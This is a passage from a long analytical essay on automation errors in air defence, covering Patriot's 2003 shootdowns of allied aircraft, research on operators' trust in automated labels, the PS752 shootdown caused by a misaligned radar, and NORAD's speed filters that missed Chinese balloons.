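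The hypothesis explains the false tracks in Kuwait better than it explains the two shootings. The RAF inquiry's explanation of the Tornado shooting relies on the aircraft's real flight path and doesn't require a ghost track. In the F/A-18 case, operators at both batteries believed that they were tracking the same missile. But each radar would show a ghost along its own line of sight to the aircraft, and those lines cross only at the aircraft, so the two ghosts would have appeared in different places unless the network merged them. The battery that held fire on the second F/A-18 had looked at flight data first, which suggests that the track didn't behave like a missile's.

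Postol worked with estimated battery positions and no radar recordings, and he called his paper a guess. Just after the war, he had instead suspected the way Patriot interpreted IFF signals. Raytheon declined to discuss the misidentifications with MIT Technology Review and pointed to problems outside Patriot. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention interference between radars, but its full report is classified, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

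### Three shortfalls and a very small error rate

The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The first was in identification friend or foe (IFF), where Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that a lasting fix had never gained enough support. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

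The second was a lack of shared awareness. The Board found that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis lacked the links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors, although planners tended to assume that the systems routinely exchanged data and matched each other's tracks. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". This describes the battery that shot down the Tornado very well. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because the two batteries and their command post were in contact, and the mistake spread between them. More communication would have helped White only if it had brought in a different source, such as an AWACS crew who had followed his aircraft since it left the carrier.

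The third shortfall was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which the displays and training reinforced. Automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army later restricted automatic firing.

The United States had deployed up to 40 fire units and its allies another 22, so about 60 in all. If every unit had seen every flight once, that would make 41,000 × 60, or roughly 2.5 million observations. Most units never came near most flights, but a radar that does see an aircraft sees it many times. The Board puts the number of possible observations "in the millions" without being more precise. Taking two million as an illustration, the same two mistakes look very different depending on what one divides them by:

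| Compared with | Wrong engagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 radar looks at friendly aircraft (illustrative) | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 41,000 friendly flights | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| 11 engagements by US units | 2 | 18% |
| 10 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 | 10% |
| 1 engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile | 1 | 100% |

The count of eleven comes from Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. A crew has to decide only after the computer has shown a missile, and nearly all of the two million harmless looks never reach that point. The share of alarms worth firing at that turn out to be friends, which was nearly one in five, is therefore more relevant to the crew than the rate of one error in a million looks, though an engineer might be proud of that rate.

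As in the earlier example of silent aircraft, the share of engagements that are mistakes depends as much on how many missiles the enemy fires as on the software's error rate. If the batteries had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. They engaged only nine, so reducing the share to 1% would have required an error rate about 22 times lower, or one wrong engagement in 22 million looks.

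Two wrong engagements is also a very small count. By the usual statistics for rare events, it is compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 wrong engagements in such a war, or roughly 3% to 44% of all engagements. The 18% figure is therefore a poor forecast, although it accurately records what happened.

Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, so in this war the rule for recognising them could only cause mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. Narrowing it would not have reduced the troops' protection against the ballistic missiles that Iraq did fire. The rule for ballistic missiles is harder to judge, because it led to one terrible error and nine correct engagements.

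The Board called those nine interceptions a "substantial success". It declared eight of them successful because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine Iraqi missiles killed anyone or caused damage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

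Some scepticism was natural after the exaggerated claims of 1991, and Postol said in April 2003 that he would believe the new figures only if he saw the data. The Board's finding deserves more trust than the Army's early claims did, because it drew on independent sensors and came more than a year later. The Board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. Their short range, however, left crews little time.

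### Rule, equipment, crew and command

McCarthy's thesis goes through the Tornado case level by level, from the battery to the combined headquarters in Qatar. At each level he asks which safety requirement people failed to enforce and why they acted as they did. The method comes from Leveson, who supervised the thesis and had earlier helped write the criteria for complete software requirements. McCarthy relied on the two public reports, so his contribution is mainly to show who could have prevented what. His findings fall into four groups:

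| Type of cause | In the Tornado case |
|---|---|
| Rule | The missile criteria covered weapons from all over the world, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire on the resulting label |
| Equipment | The transponder probably lost power, the cockpit had no warning for this fault, and the battery's communications set had not arrived |
| Crew | The Patriot crew believed the label and fired instead of waiting |
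| Command | Headquarters let an isolated battery operate without Mode 1 codes, gave it no narrower criteria, trained its crew to trust the system, and routed aircraft past it |

The groups overlap. McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have read out narrower missile criteria over the radio relay for the crew to type into the computer. If he is right, the broad criteria were only a starting point that someone was responsible for adjusting to Iraq, and the fault in the rule was partly a fault of command. He gives no source for this claim, though, and the RAF inquiry refers only to criteria programmed into the computer.

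Headquarters had deliberately let the battery operate alone because nearby troops needed protection from ballistic missiles, which the crew could provide without the missing equipment. McCarthy could not determine whether anyone had considered how this isolation would affect the safety of friendly aircraft. Headquarters could apparently have let the battery fire at ballistic missiles but not at anti-radiation missiles until its links worked. That would have left the battery's radar exposed to anti-radiation missiles, which Iraq might not have had.

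The crew deserves less blame. They followed their rules of engagement, had a minute, and could see almost nothing that contradicted the symbol. McCarthy recommends training operators to recognise a wrong classification from an object's flight characteristics and to override it. This is sensible, but it requires that operators have time to look and permission to wait. Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching rote drills over critical thinking. In 2004 his laboratory began its own study of how the crews worked.

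Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the F/A-18. The crew and command causes are fairly clear, since two batteries and a command post reinforced one another's mistake and the centre gave the order. The rule's role is unknown because Central Command did not disclose which criteria White's aircraft met, whether its transponder answered, or what speed the computers had recorded.

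## 2004 to 2026: research on why operators accept wrong outputs

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot crews had shot down two allied aircraft. Hawley, who led the resulting study, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Vane's email described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had been warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992 and was not surprised by the shootings.

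Boards of inquiry had already worked out what the crews did. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such mistakes were almost inevitable, and he suspected an "absolute trust in automation". For the Patriot Vigilance project, Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and work. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, sets out what they told Vane that October. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.)

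### How crews learned to trust the label

In the team's account, the first cause was "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated functions without working out how this would affect the crew, and left the operators whatever tasks the computer could not handle. Nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them.

A series of Army tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors and make up for them, but never tested whether they could.

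Instructors taught air battles with the same rote drills they used for setting up the equipment. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews and put inexperienced people in key posts at battery and battalion level. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

On this account, someone who knew only what the Army had taught could reasonably conclude that a missile symbol meant a missile, so the crews' trust was hardly a mental lapse. One weakness of the study is that the team reasoned backwards from two shootings and had no comparison group. Crews from the same training system also made nine correct engagements. The chain explains why nobody challenged a wrong label, but not how often an unchallenged label would lead to a shooting.

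Hawley recalls a warrant officer from the Army's inquiry telling him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Such a prediction would be stronger evidence than an explanation written afterward, but the paper was an unpublished draft until 2005, when the laboratory issued a version, so outsiders can't easily check what the original predicted.

### PDB-6 and the changes that followed

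The team recommended that the Army redesign the controls and command arrangements so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise that decision required.

A new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), was supposed to correct many of the faults that surfaced in 2003. It came with a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the room from which the crew of an Aegis cruiser fights. The center was meant to give the people deciding on a launch a wider view than two operators in a van could have.

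The Army trained a unit on PDB-6 from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and then tested it in the field. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft remained "all-too-frequent" in the test, as did the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections. Hawley gives no rates. The unit had completed its training without reaching the required level of performance, so the results can't show how much of the trouble came from the software rather than the crews. Testers also rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test even less informative.

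Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly ignored this, partly for bureaucratic reasons. Before release, the programme manager had to produce a plan for repairing any equipment fault that testing exposed, but the evaluators had no authority to demand a plan for training faults from the commands responsible.

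After the Tornado shooting, commanders put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the automatic mode could fire. By Hawley's account, this contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, because the officer who ordered the launchers activated did not mean to trigger a launch. Engineers later added a Weapon Safe setting, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal.

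The laboratory also worked with the air-defence school on a trial course based on deliberate practice, in which expert instructors use hard cases to improve a crew's skill. Soldiers from an operational unit tried it, with good results. Units could later get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. In 2011 the same article quoted the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who had found in the latest Patriot test that the system still required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

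By 2017 Hawley thought the Army had learned the most important lesson, that the system is not always right. Trainees learned how to query the computer about a doubtful label, and more people oversaw engagement decisions. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

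That last detail fits an earlier warning by Hawley and Mares (2007), who wrote in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the surprises of 2003 were only examples of a larger class, and that adding those events to training would not be enough. A crew that has rehearsed the Tornado case may recognise a similar one but still not know what to do when the computer makes a different mistake. Hawley's view is one person's judgement, and he had argued the point for 25 years, but he had unusual access and was criticising his own employer.

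### Missed events and wrongly followed advice

In laboratory experiments, psychologists give some people an automated aid, withhold it from others and count each group's mistakes. Hawley's team could not make this comparison for the 2003 shootings. The psychologists distinguish between errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. The 2003 shootings resemble errors of commission, except that the crews had little contrary information.

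In the best-known experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had no computer aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that the students without the aid did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied solely on their instruments.

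This is stronger evidence than a case study because the aid was the main difference between the groups. The aid should have helped, but the students who had it did worse. Like a Patriot crew, the students watched a mostly reliable system for occasional trouble. However, they were not trained operators, they were in no danger, and they had instruments that could reveal the computer's mistakes. The experiment can therefore show that people neglect a check they are able to make, but not how a crew behaves when it has nothing to check against.

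In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong advice. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing events the computer didn't report). The reduction in commission errors is mildly encouraging for air defence, where following a wrong label can kill a friendly pilot. The training results also suggest that learning to doubt a computer's output doesn't help people notice what is missing from it.

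Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Careful people may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing the readings they would have expected. An investigator should therefore treat even a crew's sincere report of having checked with caution.

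### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

More recent studies use a task closer to air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten seconds for each of the first five and seven for each of the last five.

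In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and fitted a curve to test this. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

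The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there were few real experts. By the published coefficients, the curve seems to reach 16% only at a score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%, hardly lower than where it began. The other effects were small too. Participants followed the algorithm about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when they read that it had been extensively tested.

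Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because the advice was often right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore counted switches to wrong advice separately. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

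| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, predicted share when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets gave way to wrong advice less than half as often. Practice scores may partly explain this. With two possible answers, 52% is about what guessing would produce, and a person who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer to the computer's. But the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

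The measure probably understates how persuasive the advice was, because it counts only switches and so leaves out anyone whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers in these rounds were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, members of the public who started out right switched to follow wrong advice about 35% of the time (18.2 / 0.52), and cadets did so about 11% of the time. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

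Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure looks doubtful because the 1,592 rounds are roughly all the easier rounds in which the public received AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580), so they must include many in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

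The study can't establish that education explains the cadets' results, because West Point selects its students, 72% of these cadets were men against 43% of the public group, and the surveys took place three years apart, during which AI tools became far more common. The 236 cadets were also volunteers from the 529 the course director had emailed, and they earned a small course bonus.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public group. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting an assurance about the system, and Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable. Trusting such an assurance is sensible if it is true.

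The survey task has the friend-or-enemy choice and the time pressure of a live engagement, but it lacks the danger, the hours of waiting and the commander who expects a quick answer. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label first and may never form an opinion of its own. That probably makes wrong advice harder to resist in a real battery. But a crew that has trained for months should know the task better than a participant who has had five practice rounds.

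### Careless operators, impossible tasks or bad habits

Vane's complaint about a lack of vigilance applies first to the operators. After the F/A-18 shooting, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. The experiments give this view some support, since people neglected instruments that would have corrected them, and some pilots checked more than others.

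Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The experiments also give reason to doubt that discipline would help, because holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance and partners did not catch each other's mistakes. Replacing one person is unlikely to help much when ordinary people keep making the same error in the same set-up.

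Supervising an automated system may be too hard for anyone. Engineers automate a task because the computer does it better than a person, then keep a person to notice when the computer is wrong. Hawley and Mares call this the Catch-22 of supervisory control. People are poor at watching for rare faults, and the longer they only watch, the more they lose the skill and awareness they need to take over.

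Patriot's history made this worse. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk seemed acceptable. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, but the inherited mode gave its operators few chances to intervene. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe the same limit in rule-based systems generally. Such systems often perform well in predictable settings but poorly in new ones.

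The design cannot be the whole explanation, because another Patriot battery held fire on the second F/A-18. Hawley himself notes that people on nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks handle complicated, dangerous equipment very reliably. The task may be nearly impossible for a bored crew with little training but only difficult for an expert one.

A more accurate computer's remaining mistakes might also be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a reason to keep training crews, but a weak argument against better software. Suppose a computer makes 100 errors and its crew catches half, so 50 get through. If an improved version makes 10 errors and the crew, now more trusting, catches only 2, 8 get through.

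The main argument for blaming the Army is that its tests had revealed the classification errors before the war, but it neither corrected them fully nor told the crews. It rewarded speed and trust, and after 2003 it pressed ahead with PDB-6 although similar problems had appeared again. A defender of the Army could reply that speed was right for the main threat, since a crew that hesitates over a real ballistic missile may not get another chance to intercept it, and the nine engagements of missiles show that fast reactions were useful. "Culture" is also a loose explanation that can be fitted to almost any accident, and for Patriot it comes largely from Hawley.

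The organisational explanation is the strongest for 2003 because it doesn't require guessing what the operators were thinking. The Army could have told crews that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, regardless of the crews' temperament or the system's design. The design explanation has better experimental support, and the two are compatible, since the Army decided which mode to use and how long to train. Carelessness explains the least, because it may account for differences between operators but not for three command posts accepting the same wrong label.

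### When a human check adds protection

Telling a crew to be more sceptical helps little unless the crew can distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Suppose Patriot computers raise 100 missile alarms, 80 for real missiles and 20 for friendly aircraft, roughly the proportion in 2003. The numbers below compare three crews.

| What the crew does | Friendly aircraft hit | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
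| Approves every alarm | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses 30% of alarms at random | 14 | 24 |
| Follows a separate reading that is right 90% of the time | 2 | 8 |

The crew that refuses at random saves six aircraft and lets 24 missiles through. It is no better at telling aircraft from missiles than the crew that approves everything. Only the separate reading improves the decision. Even then, a commander has to judge whether saving 18 aircraft is worth letting eight missiles through, which depends on where the missiles would land.

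A reading is a useful check only if it is independent of whatever went wrong. If a classification rule is too broad, the aircraft's measured speed can expose the error even though it comes from the same radar, because only the label is wrong. If the radar is showing an object that isn't there, the speed it reports for that object may also be false. Hawley attributes the track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference, much as Postol had guessed. In that case, checking the speed might not have been enough, and the crew would have needed another sensor or someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

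The crew also needs time to use the evidence. Hawley writes that the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide, while the RAF inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because ten seconds might be enough to read a speed off the screen but hardly enough to call another unit and wait for an answer.

Operators can interpret the evidence only if they know how fast and how steeply a real missile would travel and which mistakes the computer tends to make. Hawley recommends that crews learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they should check it more closely. This takes practice on cases where the computer is wrong, which are rare in ordinary duty.

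Finally, operators need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 had been ordered to launch. A crew whose instructors have rewarded only fast engagement may have the same formal right to refuse but be much less likely to use it.

A shortage of any one of these can reduce the benefit of the others. In the example above, the separate reading could save 18 aircraft. If the crew has time to look in only half of the cases, understands the reading in half of those, and is willing to refuse in half of those, the crew saves 18 × ½ × ½ × ½, or about two. Weapon Safe prevents the computer from firing before anyone has agreed, but an operator with no other evidence can only approve the label or refuse it on a guess.

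In a heavy missile attack there may be no time to check each launch, and Hawley accepts that a highly automated mode is then necessary. People can still use their judgement beforehand, when they choose the mode, the types of target it covers and the airspace in which it may fire. For years, US policy has required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining the term. In Hawley's experience, officials have considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

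## 2020 to 2023: wrong radar alignment and filters that hid slow objects

In 2003 Patriot computers mislabelled friendly aircraft. A wrong setting can also mislead a crew earlier in the process, by showing an object in the wrong place or keeping it off the screen. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner after a working radar showed it in the wrong direction. In early 2023 North America's defence radars were also working, but their filters discarded slow objects, and NORAD had missed several Chinese balloons.

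### An airliner from the wrong direction

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January 2020. Less than three minutes later a missile hit it, and all 176 people on board died.

Four hours earlier, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack and put its air defences on high alert. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, had stationed a Tor-M1 west of Tehran. The Tor-M1 is a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar and missiles with a range of about 12 km.

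The sequence below comes mostly from Iran AAIB's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), the final report of the country's accident investigation board. The detection time is from an interim report, Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), with a stated error of plus or minus three seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:54 | The crew moves the vehicle about 100 metres and fails to realign it with north |
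| 5:55 | Controllers let Flight 752 start its engines, after asking the air defences |
| 6:07 | The crew switches the unit from standby to operation |
| 6:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 6:14:19 | He reports it to his command centre, but the message does not get through |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 6:14:57 | The missile's fuse goes off near the aircraft |
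| 6:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

A radar on a vehicle measures direction relative to the vehicle's front. To get a compass bearing, the computer adds the vehicle's heading, so a wrong heading shifts every bearing by the same amount. For example, if the vehicle faces north and an aircraft is due east, the radar measures 90 degrees. The computer should add a heading of 0 degrees and display a bearing of 90. If the stored heading is wrongly set to 105 degrees, the display shows 195, slightly west of south.

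Iran's investigators put the error at 105 degrees, but the bearings they print give a slightly different figure:

| | True | On the operator's display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the aircraft from the unit | 143° | 250° | 107° |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° | 56° | 107° |

(309 + 107 is 416, which is 56 after subtracting a full turn of 360.) The interim report gave the error as 107 degrees, and the final report changed it to 105 without explanation. The difference did not matter to the operator, but it might explain why the unit's data placed the first missile's last position about 400 metres south of the aircraft's path, although that missile certainly damaged the aircraft. At 12 km, two degrees amount to about 420 metres, and correcting the data by 107 degrees instead of 105 would move the missile north, towards the path. So 107 may be the better figure if the missile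 exploded near the limit of its range.

The alignment error rotated the whole picture without distorting it. The airliner was flying within 14 degrees of straight towards the unit, and the display showed the same angle. The error did not affect the airliner's distance, speed or height, but it made the airliner appear to come from the wrong direction. This mattered because an object climbing away from Tehran's airport is very probably an airliner, while one approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, could be the expected American attack.

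### Forty-three seconds

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the target. Brigadier General Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh may have been counting only the last part of the 43 seconds. He also said the air-defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles, so the operator had a reason to expect one.

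The operator classified the target himself, and the misalignment did not affect some of the evidence that it wasn't a missile. The flight recorder's last readings show the aircraft climbing through about 7,900 feet above sea level at an airspeed of 250 knots. Cruise missiles usually fly much faster and don't climb steadily as they approach. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which drew on specialists from several Canadian departments, concludes that the misalignment should not have changed how the operator saw the aircraft's speed or vertical movement. However, the specialists could not find out how precisely this model displayed altitude, and Iran has not given outsiders the unit's recordings, so it is less certain than in the Vincennes case that the crew could see on their display that the aircraft was climbing.

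Identification friend or foe may not have helped. The airliner's transponder was working, but civil transponders respond to interrogations in one radio band, and Russian military interrogators are known to transmit in another, so an operator using one would receive no reply from any airliner. The Canadian team could not establish whether this unit had such an interrogator.

The operator's report does not appear in the centre's recordings, and after 20 seconds without an answer he fired. The procedure did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre, so it had no gap here by the completeness criteria described earlier. But this rule was only an instruction to the operator, and the launcher evidently worked without the centre's approval. With an automatic receipt for each message, he would at least have known whether the centre was still deciding or had never received his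 report.

Someone in the air-defence network knew about the flight. Since about 4 a.m., airliners had needed military approval to start their engines, and Flight 752 received it 17 minutes before take-off. The military also had the flight plan and access to the civil radar picture. Iran has not disclosed whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit. If nobody did, one part of the military had correctly identified the aircraft while the crew of a launcher a few kilometres from the flight path still had it listed as unknown.

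### What Canada and Ukraine disputed

Iran's strongest evidence for the alignment error is a re-enactment during the judicial proceedings. A Boeing 737 twice flew a similar route from the same airport while two missile units stood where the original had been. Operators of the correctly aligned unit saw the aircraft come from the airport, while operators of the unit set up with the alignment error saw it approach from the west. This confirms the effect of such an error, but not that the original unit had it on the night of the shootdown. The civil investigators watched only the civil and joint parts of the exercise.

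The Canadian team used classified intelligence and still agreed with much of Iran's account. It thought the misalignment was likely, found no sign that anyone had planned the shooting, and had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without permission.

It found the explanation of how the error arose much less convincing. A Tor normally doesn't need realignment after moving 100 metres under its own power. A crew is more likely to lose the alignment by powering the vehicle down and transporting it on a trailer. The unit had reached the area around midnight, so the error could have been six hours old.

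The team also doubted that a unit on high alert would have stayed on standby until 6:07. This detail matters because it determines how many chances there were to notice the fault:

| Version of events | Earlier departures the misaligned unit could have seen |
|---|---|
| On standby until 6:07, as Iran says | 0 |
| Misaligned at 4:54 and operating from then on | 4 |
| Misaligned and operating since about midnight | 9 |

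In the last two versions, a series of airliners would have appeared to come from the southwest. The operator should have asked his command about them, and the command should have noticed that his directions did not match its own. The Canadian team judged it "very likely" that the command missed many such opportunities. The team's reasoning is sensible, but it published no record of these exchanges. The earlier flights could have passed safely because the radar was switched off or because the command identified each one in time, so their safe passage does not settle the question.

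The larger objection was that Iran's investigators treated the military's actions as outside their scope, apart from a short account of the launch. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) lists the continuation of civil flights after the missile attack among the main questions. In *Canada confirms receipt of Iran's accident investigation final report* (2021), Global Affairs Canada complained that Iran had still not explained why it did not close its airspace. At 3:40 that morning, American regulators had barred US airlines from flying over Iran because of the risk of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on their distribution list.

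Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying a departing airliner as low. After the accident, the investigators asked it to reassess the risk in light of what had happened, and it again found the flight safe. The investigators criticized the assessment for ignoring the hours just after a change of alert, when people are still adjusting. A simpler weakness is that the military relied on the approval before engine start, which worked at the airport but did not protect the aircraft from an operator who may never have heard of the approval.

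Ukraine's distrust had built up over several months. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes an unnamed Ukrainian official who called the interim account "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often. Iranian officials had denied for three days that a missile was involved, and bulldozers had cleared wreckage from the site. That conduct is a good reason to demand the recordings, but it is not evidence against the alignment error.

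An Iranian military prosecutor reported indictments against ten people. The interim report claims that new military measures had made a repeat unlikely, but doesn't describe them. Canada found no concrete measures in the final report either, so outsiders can't tell whether Iranian crews now check their alignment differently.

### Why radars discard slow objects

A radar receives echoes from hills, waves, rain and birds as well as aircraft. Most of these move slowly or not at all, so engineers use speed to remove them. An object moving towards a radar raises the frequency of the echo by

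2 × speed / wavelength.

On a radar with a wavelength of 23 cm, an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 2,170 cycles per second. A balloon drifting towards the radar at 15 metres per second shifts it by only 130. A filter that discards echoes with small shifts removes the hills, most of the rain and the balloon. The computer can achieve a similar result by calculating each track's speed from successive positions and hiding the slow tracks. Engineers call such a filter a velocity gate. It selects by speed, unlike the range gate, which selects by position.

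In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects*, Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, explains that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so the forces filter out whatever doesn't resemble the threats they expect. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Lieutenant General Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian members of parliament that NORAD's sensors were set up to detect the bombers and cruise missiles it expected.

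The rule was mis-specified because it treated all slow objects as not worth showing, much as the ozone program suppressed readings for being too extreme. Hiding slow objects was reasonable while the only likely intruders were fast, but it failed when China began to send surveillance balloons.

At a briefing on 6 February 2023, NORAD's commander, Gen. Glen VanHerck, disclosed that NORAD had not detected four earlier balloons in real time, three of them during the Trump administration (Erickson, 2023). This would explain why several former officials denied having heard of the balloons (Good Morning America, 2023). The speed filter is a likely reason for the failures, but the public statements don't establish that it hid all four. Some may have returned echoes too weak to detect at any speed setting.

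NORAD detected the balloon that crossed North America in late January and early February 2023, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. According to Pelletier, NORAD then reviewed its data and adjusted the filter to let through slower objects with a smaller radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. NORAD has not published the old or new limits.

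### The price of a lower threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month, a radar network receives echoes from 10 surveillance balloons and 50,000 harmless slow things, such as flocks of birds, patches of weather and research balloons. Its engineers can choose between four settings:

| The filter hides everything slower than | Surveillance balloons missed | Harmless contacts shown | Share of slow contacts that are surveillance balloons |
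|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 10 | 20 | none |
| 60 knots | 6 | 400 | 1 in 101 |
| 30 knots | 2 | 5,000 | 1 in 626 |
| no filter | 0 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,001 |

Lowering the speed threshold from 60 knots to 30 reveals four more balloons and adds 4,600 harmless contacts, or 1,150 for each balloon. Removing the filter reveals the last two balloons and adds 22,500 harmless contacts for each. If an operator needs ten minutes to examine a contact, the 60-knot setting takes about 67 hours of work a month and the 30-knot setting takes 835, which is more than one person could do working around the clock. Without a filter, the network would need about twelve people at every hour of the day. Operators might well become careless after examining thousands of birds, so with a very low threshold they can still miss some of the balloons it was meant to reveal.

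A radar network can filter more selectively if it has more information than speed. A filter that also considered altitude could discard most birds and keep a balloon at 60,000 feet. Speed alone can't distinguish a surveillance balloon from a weather balloon drifting in the same wind.

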